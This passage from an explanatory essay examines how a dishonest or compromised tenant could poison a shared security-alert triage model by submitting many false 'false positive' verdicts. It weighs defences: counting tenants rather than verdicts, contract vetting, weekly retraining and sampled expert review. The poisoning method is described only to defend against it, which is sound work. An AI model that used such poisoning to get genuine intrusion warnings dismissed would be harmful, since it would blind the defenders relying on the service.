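Counting tenants instead of verdicts would be the most effective change in this example. Five tenants would then disagree with one, and the service would make no recommendation. To get "false positive" recommended, the attacker would need to control 45 tenants instead of submitting 90 verdicts from one. But a single dishonest tenant could still block the correct warning. Requiring ten tenants to agree would prevent fewer than ten dishonest tenants from producing a false recommendation, but the service could then make no recommendation about a detection that only five tenants have seen.

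The sixth tenant might also be honest. If its administrators use the remote-access tool every day, it would have good reason to record 90 verdicts that the activity was harmless, and the four shares would be the same as in the attack. The right response would be to apply those verdicts only to that tenant. Including the organisation as an input should make this possible.

### Contracts, vetting and review

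Companies are probably less likely than anonymous accounts to poison a shared model. Like the organisations in a joint federated project, a customer of a security service has a contract. It also has a payment record and named analysts, so an attacker risks being identified. The vendor can also inspect the alerts behind the verdicts. A tenant that wanted to record 90 false verdicts would first need 90 incidents to grade, and a sudden series of them from one company might look suspicious.

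Recovery should also be easier than in federated learning. Microsoft's 2024 design trains a new triage model every week from stored verdicts. If the company discovered a dishonest tenant, it could delete that tenant's verdicts and have a clean model within days. The operator of a federated system usually has to wait for honest updates to overwrite a backdoor.

However, a contract with a company does not bind an intruder who has stolen its analyst's password. The intruder gains access to a tenant that has already passed every check, and has an obvious motive to get the intrusion dismissed. The comparison with federated learning also understates the risk, because a service with thousands of customers cannot know each of them as well as partners in a joint project know one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning did little harm in such projects, but they measured overall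 accuracy, which does not show that a single rare detection would be safe.

Expert reviewers can catch false verdicts only in the sample they check. For the 2026 paper on the threat-detection agent, Microsoft's experts reviewed 1,764 of its alerts, which is a lot of skilled work. If reviewers checked that many of the invented service's 600,000 verdicts at random, they would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the 90 false ones. They would do better to start with detections for which one tenant supplies most of the verdicts. For some of those, no other tenant will have seen the activity, so the reviewers will have to investigate the alerts themselves.
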